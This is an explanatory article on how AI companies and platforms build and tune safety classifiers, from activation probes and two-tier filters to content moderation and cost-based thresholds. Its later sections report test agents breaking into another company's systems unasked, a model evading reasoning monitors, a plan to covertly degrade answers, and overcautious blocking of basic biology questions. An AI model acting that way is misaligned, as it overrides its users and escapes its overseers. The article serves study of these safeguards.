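Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is the intercept and zₜ is the score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A plain probe of this kind performed much worse than the final version, for two reasons. The first is that scores jump around from token to token, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over a sliding window of M tokens:

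z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The classifier averages its scores over a window of 16 tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows gave worse results. Suppose 15 tokens have a score of −2 and one has a score of 8. That score alone would correspond to a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average over the window is −1.4, which corresponds to 20%, so the answer continues. If the content is harmful, the scores should stay high for many tokens and pull the average up. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

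The other problem is that the label applies to the whole exchange, although a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. For example, two answers might both open with a paragraph on the history of chemistry, before one continues harmlessly and the other explains how to make a weapon. If training counts every token equally, the same opening is labelled "harmless" in one example and "harmful" in the other, which pushes the probe towards giving a paragraph of history a 50% probability of being harmful.

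Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the loss at each token with a softmax of the averaged scores:

loss = Σ wₜ × lossₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

The weights wₜ add up to 1, and nearly all the weight goes to the tokens that the probe considers most harmful. Take an answer with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three points. The weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, and the effect depends on the label:

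| Label of the exchange | Loss if all points count equally | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

With equal weights, the probe has a large loss on the harmful answer because it gives the opening low scores. Softmax weights nearly eliminate this loss, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score. On the harmless answer, they increase the loss from the one confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single flag would cut off the rest of the answer.

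Each change improved the probe on its own, and the two together worked best. Using activations from every layer also worked better than using only some layers. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons, the best probe let through about 1.4% of harmful answers. This was better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as good as the larger one from the second stage. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

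### The finished system

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, an external classifier, meaning a separate language model that reads the text, examines the exchange as well. This one is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × external classifier score

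The researchers ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, which cleared about 109 of every 110, so the system flagged 0.05% of all queries.

The costs of the four systems, as a percentage of the first one's, were as follows.

| System | Runs on every exchange | Share escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Both classifiers | none | 100% |
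| Exchange classifier | Large classifier | none | 150% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Smaller classifier | about 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe followed by external classifier | Probe | about 5.5% | 3.5% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the compute used if it guards Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller chatbot, because the external classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards.

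Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the external classifier, so the total now depends mainly on how many exchanges the probe escalates. Raising the probe's threshold until it escalated half as many would nearly halve the cost, but it would also keep more of the harmful exchanges from reaching the second stage.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 also start with a classifier that needs little compute and end with one that needs more. The first classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, the two areas in which OpenAI considers the models capable enough to need special safeguards. A student's question about cell membranes is therefore likely to be escalated, just like a question about making a virus more contagious. The probe in Anthropic's system, by contrast, already tries to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous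 ones.

Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising harm, so a topic classifier should miss less. But biologists and programmers have many harmless conversations on these topics, and the second tier has to examine them all. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier side by side, one that processes text and one that processes activations. A flag from either escalates the conversation.

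The second tier is a "safety reasoner", a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats an answer belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for vetted access, which allows some answers that the filter would block for other users, though not the most dangerous ones.

Sol and Terra use activation classifiers as an additional safeguard for higher-risk uses. These classifiers detect signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When they find any, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. If the content is harmless, the answer continues, so a false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer.

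### What changed with GPT-6

The filters against misuse stayed largely the same in the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and activation classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models that followed later in September, use the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

OpenAI has made its safeguards stricter for users it considers high-risk. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious limit on what the model will help with, which the company can switch on for these users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitoring systems now take in more context for these users, to catch abuse spread across several conversations.

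The larger addition is a set of classifiers that look for harm caused by the model itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. The new monitor reads Astra's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't authorise, such as deleting files or transferring private data. It can pause or end the task, but the model doesn't wait for it to check each action, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests from outside software also arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones, and in those cases the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the task.

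By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The models' written reasoning may be getting less informative, though. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests. Monitors that can also see the model's actions have more information.

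### What a second classifier adds

All these designs rely on two classifiers working better than one. The size of the improvement depends on how the company combines them and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two classifiers misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The next table compares two extremes. Errors are independent if a mistake by one classifier doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong too, and they coincide if both classifiers always fail on the same messages.

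| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, coinciding errors | False positives, independent errors | False positives, coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either may block | 0.25% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Both must flag | 9.75% | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

When either of two classifiers can block a message, a harmful message gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 5% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, a twentyfold improvement over one classifier. The second classifier adds expense without catching more harmful messages if both miss the same ones.

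If both filters must flag a message to block it, recall falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% with independent errors, but false positives almost disappear. In the previous section, a filter with these error rates had a precision of only 8.7% when one message in 10,000 was harmful. Requiring an independent second flag would raise the precision to 98.9%. Independence is therefore useful under both rules, since it reduces misses when either filter may block and reduces false positives when both must flag, although in the second case it also increases misses.

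Most real pairs of classifiers are somewhere between the two extremes, and even a weak connection matters. If each misses a share m of harmful messages and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each classifier misses 5% (m = 5%), a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses nearly triples the joint miss rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint rate is 2.6%, so the second classifier stops only about half of what the first one misses.

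An ordinary cascade catches a message only if both classifiers flag it, because a message that the first stage passes never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful messages, even a perfect second stage can't raise the overall recall above 90%. This is why Cunningham and colleagues chose a low threshold for the first stage of their earlier cascade, so that it flagged the vast majority of their known attacks. If the first stage catches 99% and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the overall recall is about 94%.

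Anthropic's weighted score is a compromise between the two rules for exchanges that the probe escalates. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when its final score is above 0, and the external classifier gives it a score of −3. If the probe's score is 1, the final score is −0.8 and the exchange passes. If the probe's score is 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange, even though it would have passed on the external classifier's score alone. If the probe doesn't escalate an exchange, the external classifier never scores it and so can't cause it to be blocked.

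Companies sometimes add a classifier to cover a known gap in their existing filters. In July 2026, Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 that blocks a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A classifier trained on exactly what the others miss makes different errors by design, but it may do nothing against new techniques.

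### Do real classifiers make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their collection of about 7,000 attack exchanges. They measured the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of classifiers, which is 1 if both rank the exchanges in the same order from least to most suspicious and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The probe's correlation with the larger external classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers.

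A low correlation isn't necessarily a good sign, because a classifier that scored at random would have a correlation of about 0 with any other. Better evidence is that averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only a little. The researchers picked the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger external classifier.

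The probe may add information because it uses the chatbot's activations, while both external classifiers use the text. But its training data came from the same source as theirs. The researchers trained the probe on labels from another classifier, which had learned from Anthropic's synthetic examples. If the constitution leaves out a kind of harm, or the examples misrepresent it, the probe and the external classifiers are all likely to miss it.

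OpenAI tries to avoid some of this overlap by training its classifiers separately from training the chatbot to refuse dangerous biology requests. Its figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that the checks within the monitoring system still overlap considerably. OpenAI reports the following recall for its checks on prompts, on answers and overall, measured on a set of deliberately difficult cases. The fourth column shows what the overall recall would be if the two checks made independent errors.

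| Area | Prompts | Answers | If errors were independent | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but presumably a case counts as caught if either check flags it. If so, the answer check misses 42% of the biology cases that the prompt check misses, compared with about 10% of all biology cases. In cybersecurity, it misses 77% of the cases that the prompt check misses, compared with 20% of all cases, so adding the prompt check raises recall by less than one percentage point over the answer check alone.

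## How do online platforms use classifiers to moderate content?

Online platforms also combine filters whose errors overlap, but people correct some of the mistakes. Staff review doubtful posts, users report what the filters missed, and authors appeal removals. Suppose someone posts a photo of a chessboard with the caption "Tonight I kill you, Dave". The post is harmless, but a typical moderation system could mishandle it at several points. The scores and thresholds below are invented, and platforms differ in the details.

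### Matching against known material

The platform first checks whether the photo is a copy of an image that someone has already judged illegal or harmful. An exact file comparison would miss a resized copy, so platforms use perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) outlines the usual steps, citing the British regulator Ofcom. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares, and gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours. The platform then compares the resulting code, called a hash, with a database of hashes of known material. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which searches for images of child sexual abuse, uses this technique.

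A simplified version might take a row of five squares and write 1 if a square is brighter than the one to its right and 0 if it isn't.

| Image | Brightness of the five squares | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful image | 200, 180, 90, 120, 60 | 1101 |
| Brighter copy of it | 220, 200, 110, 140, 80 | 1101 |
| Chessboard | 230, 30, 230, 30, 230 | 1010 |
| Inventory screen from a game | 140, 100, 140, 100, 140 | 1010 |

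Brightening the harmful image doesn't change its hash, because each square is still brighter or darker than the same neighbours as before. But the chessboard and the inventory screen share a hash because both alternate between light and dark.

Real hashes are much longer, which makes such coincidences rarer. However, platforms often accept near matches in order to catch slightly altered copies. For example, a platform might use hashes of 64 zeros and ones and accept up to 10 differences. If the digits were as random as coin flips, an unrelated image would match a given database entry about once in 100 million times. In a database of a million entries, it would match at least one about 1% of the time. A platform with a large database therefore needs longer hashes or a stricter rule. Real images don't produce random digits, and two images with regular patterns are more likely to match than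 two ordinary photos.

Matching is technically a kind of classification. It resembles the nearest-neighbour method, except that the system stores only harmful examples and ignores any that are too different from the image being checked. Because matching only detects copies, it misses every new harmful image, however blatant, until someone adds it to the database. A trained classifier can flag an image that nobody has reviewed.

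Classifiers and matching systems also produce different false positives. A nudity classifier might understandably flag a medical photo. A matching system can match a chessboard to an image of abuse, because the hash contains almost nothing about what the picture shows. If someone accidentally adds a harmless picture to the database, the system will flag every copy of it.

Platforms can also look for exact matches to items on a list. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocks a link to child sexual exploitation material, it deletes other posts that contain the link and rejects new ads that use it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* (2026). Exact matching rules out chance resemblance, so nearly all false positives come from links that shouldn't be on the list. It can't find unlisted links, and Meta has added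 detectors based on language models for ads that look harmless but direct people to exploitation material.

### Scores and the review queue

The chessboard photo matches nothing in the database, so the platform's classifiers score the post for each policy. The post gets 0.60 for threats, 0.25 for harassment and almost 0 for nudity and spam. The platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9 for threats, sends those between 0.3 and 0.9 to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up. Thresholds can differ by policy.

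Reviewers can't check every post in the middle band, so software sorts the queue by score and they start with the highest-scoring posts. Suppose the queue receives 60,000 posts a day, and the scores are well calibrated and evenly spread within each row of the table.

| Score | Posts per day | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.9 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 40,000 | 16,000 |

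If the reviewers can check 20,000 posts a day, they find 13,000 that break the rules and never reach the 40,000 with scores below 0.5. The effective lower threshold is therefore 0.5, and the official one of 0.3 has no effect. If the platform then halves its review staff, the effective threshold rises to about 0.63 and the reviewers find only about 7,300 rule-breaking posts. The system's recall falls even though nobody has changed the classifier or its official thresholds. A news event that doubles the number of suspicious posts would raise the effective threshold by the same amount.

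The chess post, with a score of 0.60, gets a review before the staff cuts but not after them. Without a review, it stays up, which is the right result, but a real threat with the same score also stays up.

A platform can lower the effective threshold without hiring anyone by taking harmless posts out of the queue. Meta uses language models to do this for clearly harmless posts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

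Platforms can also rank posts by the harm they might do, for example by multiplying the classifier's score by the expected number of views. A post with a score of 0.4 and 100,000 expected views then ranks above one with a score of 0.8 and 1,000 expected views. This lets reviewers prevent more views of harmful posts, but a threat in a small group chat ends up near the bottom of the queue.

### User reports and appeals

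If the understaffed platform never reviews the chess post but Dave's aunt reports it, her report sends it back to the reviewers. User reports can catch posts that the classifiers scored too low, but only if someone sees the post, objects to it and reports it. A harmful post may go unreported in a private group whose members all approve of it.

A hurried reviewer reads the caption, overlooks the chessboard and removes the post. The author appeals, and a second reviewer restores it. Counting such reversals can give a misleading estimate of the platform's error rate. Suppose the platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. Authors appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the justified ones. The appeal reviewers restore 80% of the harmless posts they check and, by mistake, 5% of the harmful ones.

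| | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 100,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Harmful posts | 900,000 | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 18,250 |

The platform reverses 28% of the removals that authors appeal, which is 1.8% of all removals, but 10% of its removals are wrong. If it made appeals harder to file and authors filed half as many, reversals would also halve, but the error rate would stay the same.

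Not all restored posts were removed by mistake. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company also restores posts when circumstances change, and it finds some of its errors without an appeal. Appeals also reveal very little about harmful posts that stay up, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain.

Reversals are even less informative if the appeal goes to a system like the one that made the original decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban on Facebook or Instagram was often through more AI. If both systems miss the same context, such as the chessboard, the appeal fails and the mistake looks like a confirmed violation in the statistics.

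### The Discord bans

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord apologised for wrongly banning more than 8,000 accounts since May. The users had uploaded harmless images, including chessboards and spreadsheets, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user said Discord had flagged a screenshot from the game Minecraft as child sexual abuse material.

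GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's explanation of two separate failures. In one, the system that compares uploads with known harmful material flagged harmless images as similar. Discord expects some false positives of this kind, so a staff member is supposed to check every flag before the company acts on it. Until then, the user can't upload anything but keeps the account.

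The other failure was a bug in that process that caused the software to ban the accounts instead of pausing their uploads. Staff reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug prevented the software from lifting the bans automatically.

If this explanation is right, the human reviewers made the correct decisions and the software failed to carry them out, so more careful review wouldn't have helped. More accurate matching would have reduced the number of bans, but the wrongful flags behind them were already rare. Discord counted around 8,400 affected accounts, including 200 from the last weekend. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected about one in 24,000. Without the bug, most of these people would have been unable to upload files for a while. Discord could probably have found the bug much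 sooner by checking whether the accounts its staff had cleared were still banned.

Discord's chief technology officer said that grids, which attracted most of the attention, led to only about 200 of the bans, and that roughly 8,000 involved other images. Discord did not explain in its statement why grids matched. Their regular pattern of light and dark squares may have resembled an entry in the database, as in the toy example. The company says it has restored every account, but users dispute this in a note they attached to its post, according to Windows Central.

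### Models that read the policy

Platforms have traditionally trained a separate classifier for each policy. If a platform decides to allow joking threats between friends, for example, many of the old labels become wrong, and people have to relabel the examples before engineers can retrain the classifier. Willner (2026), who has worked in moderation for nearly two decades, recalls in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that relabelling took weeks or months, so enforcement always lagged behind the written policy.

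Willner's solution is to give a language model the policy along with the post, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard, so platforms can change a rule without relabelling data. Zentropi, a company he co-founded, has built a 9-billion-parameter model for this called CoPE. Willner reports that it labels content as accurately as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, and takes less than 0.2 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

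General-purpose models tend to apply the idea of harm they learned in safety training, even when a platform's policy differs. Zentropi tries to prevent this with a method it calls contradictory example training. The name suggests that the model trains on the same content with opposite labels under different policies, so it has to use the policy to get both labels right.

As a demonstration, Willner built a filter to detect requests to undress people in photos, a form of abuse that had spread on X through its chatbot Grok. It took him about an hour, and he spent half of that time refining difficult cases. The filter did well on real requests from X, but he had used such examples to build it. He hadn't tried it on a second dataset, where he expected lower accuracy.

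Willner also concedes that the method needs rules that people can apply consistently, so it wouldn't work for a ban on anything that "feels creepy". Performance in many languages is hard to test. Most public test sets don't include the instructions their labellers received, so a model can follow its own policy perfectly and still disagree with the labels. The comparison with GPT-4o comes from the company that makes CoPE, and no independent test seems to have confirmed it.

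Faster changes also carry a risk, because a badly worded sentence in an edited policy can affect every new post within minutes. Retraining a classifier took longer but left time to notice such problems. A platform can reduce the risk by first testing the new wording on posts whose correct labels it already knows.

Meta is making a similar change. In one Meta test, language models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside companies for enforcement. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already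 doing half of Meta's content review by June.

### Meta's mistake figures

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would also need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Checking for fewer kinds of violations and raising the confidence threshold both reduce false positives but increase misses.

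Meta soon cut its mistakes by half in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta's moderation mistakes probably fell partly because it removed less content. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the numbers look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations. Removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell by 54%, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER. If the share of wrongful removals had stayed the same, that drop alone would have more than halved the number of mistakes. Removals for bullying and harassment fell by 35% and those for spam by only 16%, so this effect may not explain the whole improvement. The comparison is also rough, because Meta's mistake figures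 cover only the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports an increase in violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, a likely result of the change.

Precision is more informative because it doesn't improve just by a platform removing less. Meta's staff estimate it by relabeling samples of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it was around 91% and 92%, respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta published its first global figures in December 2025, almost a year after the policy change, so those figures can't show whether the change made its removals more accurate.

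Meta reported its mistaken removals for the third quarter of 2025 in two ways. About one in ten removals was wrong, but less than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted was wrongly removed. The first figure is 1 minus the precision. The second is close to the false positive rate, and it is far lower because nearly all of the hundreds of billions of items posted are harmless. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta wrongly removed about 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Together, these come to more than 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

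An overall precision figure mostly reflects the policies with the most removals. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose it removes 300 million spam items with a precision of 92% and 5 million items for violence with a precision of 60%. The overall precision is 91.5%, even though two in five removals for violence are wrong. Meta avoids this problem when counting wrongful removals by estimating precision for each type of harm and then adding up the mistakes.

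A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

By November 2026, some Meta employees had told the *Guardian* that the company's new AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they shouldn't (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

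Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 90 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 10 in less common ones, while the AI makes 72 and 15 on the same posts. The total falls 13%, from 100 to 87, but speakers of the less common languages face 50% more mistakes.

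## How cautious should a filter be?

In 2025, Meta decided to require a higher level of confidence before its filters removed a post, accepting that they would miss more. Anthropic made the opposite choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that kept the model from answering almost any question about biology, which led to a great many false positives. Either choice can be right, depending on how bad each kind of error is.

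### The cost rule

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Passing it is a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs C_FN, the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should flag any message that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The filter should then flag a message that is only 0.2% likely to be harmful, because the expected harm of passing it equals 2 false alarms and the expected harm of flagging it equals about 1.

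An operator can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a filter is worth running at all. The filter from the second section screened 10 million messages, missed 50 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flagged 9,999 harmless ones. The next table compares it with two crude alternatives, expressing the harm from each option's errors as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Cost of one miss | Best threshold | Flag nothing | Use the filter | Flag everything |
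|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 5,000 | 10,249 | 9,999,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 59,999 | 9,999,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000,000 | 50,009,999 | 9,999,000 |

The filter does more harm than good if a miss is less harmful than about 10.5 false alarms. If a miss is more harmful than about 200,000 false alarms, the filter is too lenient, and blocking every message would do less harm. Whether a precision of 8.7% is good or bad therefore depends on how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm.

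### What the rule assumes

The rule compares p with a threshold, so the classifier's scores have to be calibrated. The guard models in the second section had average calibration errors of around 10 to 25 percentage points, which makes a threshold of 0.1% meaningless if taken literally. Checking such low probabilities is also hard. If 1,000 messages each have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, there is a 37% chance that none of them is harmful. If each had a 0.2% chance, there would still be a 14% chance of finding none, so it is hard to tell the two rates apart with a sample of that size.

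Setting the threshold also requires estimating how much harm each kind of error does. This is feasible for spam, but nobody has a reliable figure for the harm of helping a stranger with a biological weapon. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the threshold is nearly proportional to C_FP / C_FN, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so a tenfold error in either estimate makes the threshold wrong by about a factor of ten. The harm of a miss also depends on how much the answer adds to what the person could find elsewhere. AI companies call this addition "uplift", and it grows as models improve.

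The hardest assumption to justify is that the harm from false positives can be compared with the harm from misses, because they fall on different people. A false positive can leave a student without help on homework, while a miss can hurt an attacker's victims. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of either harm, through lost customers or a damaged reputation. Adding up the harms also treats a thousand interruptions as equally bad whether they annoy a thousand people once each or make the model useless to one biologist.

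### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and released Fable 5 to everyone. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" but reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

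That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If 2% of sessions had involved biology and the classifiers had interrupted every one, those sessions would have added only two percentage points to the figure. The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?", though the same question got a normal answer later that week.

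Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Anthropic's models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 judges that the model falls short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but that this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It adds that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

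Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company couldn't block only the dangerous questions. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as this kind of research. Anthropic blocked nearly everything instead, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

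This argument applies the cost rule without numbers, and it is convincing for ambiguous requests. It can't justify blocking "What is protein?" at any plausible cost ratio, because the question has practically no chance of leading to harm. The classifier blocked it because it failed to tell easy cases apart. Anthropic's comparison with a delay is a better defence, since a biologist who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out.

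#### The hidden safeguard

As one safeguard, Anthropic planned to degrade Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. According to the system card, the company feared speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected.

According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Other critics worried that academics testing the model could no longer be sure what they were measuring. Anthropic responded the day after the launch by replacing the hidden degradation with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

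Secrecy helps a filter's operator because people trying to get around the filter can't tell when it has caught them. But it also makes each false positive much more harmful. Without a notice, a user may rely on a bad answer instead of rephrasing the question, using another model or complaining, and the company never hears about its mistake.

#### From July to November

After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls on both models within days of the launch, and Anthropic suspended access. The models returned on July 1 with the additional classifier against that jailbreak. Poireault reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

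Security specialists had already complained about the filter. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, so for him a filter meant to prevent attacks was keeping the model from the people who defend against them.

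In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the biology classifier's training data, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model, which it calls fallbacks, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually reached Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer who joked that Fable 5 still refused basic biology questions.

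Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce false positives without adding misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which has both helpful and harmful applications. But the announcement doesn't report the new classifier's recall, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the figure more narrowly, as a reduction in flags on harmless elementary biology and medical questions.

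Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that the company chose a wider safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, because the model was better at hacking. This follows the cost rule, which calls for more caution when a miss would do more harm. Even so, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, partly because Anthropic now allowed everyone to use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. Flagging such a search had been correct under the old policy, so fewer errors cannot account for the whole drop in interruptions.

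In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. It is uncertain whether the August and November figures are comparable, but if they are, biology blocks are down to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). Most biology research still goes to Opus 5.

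The objection therefore still holds for the professionals who do that research. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while offering poor public evidence that it is competent in biology. Cremieux fears that such claims will bring harsh regulation and delay new therapies. In terms of the rule, Cremieux thinks Anthropic overestimates C_FN and leaves the harm to patients who wait longer for a treatment out of C_FP.

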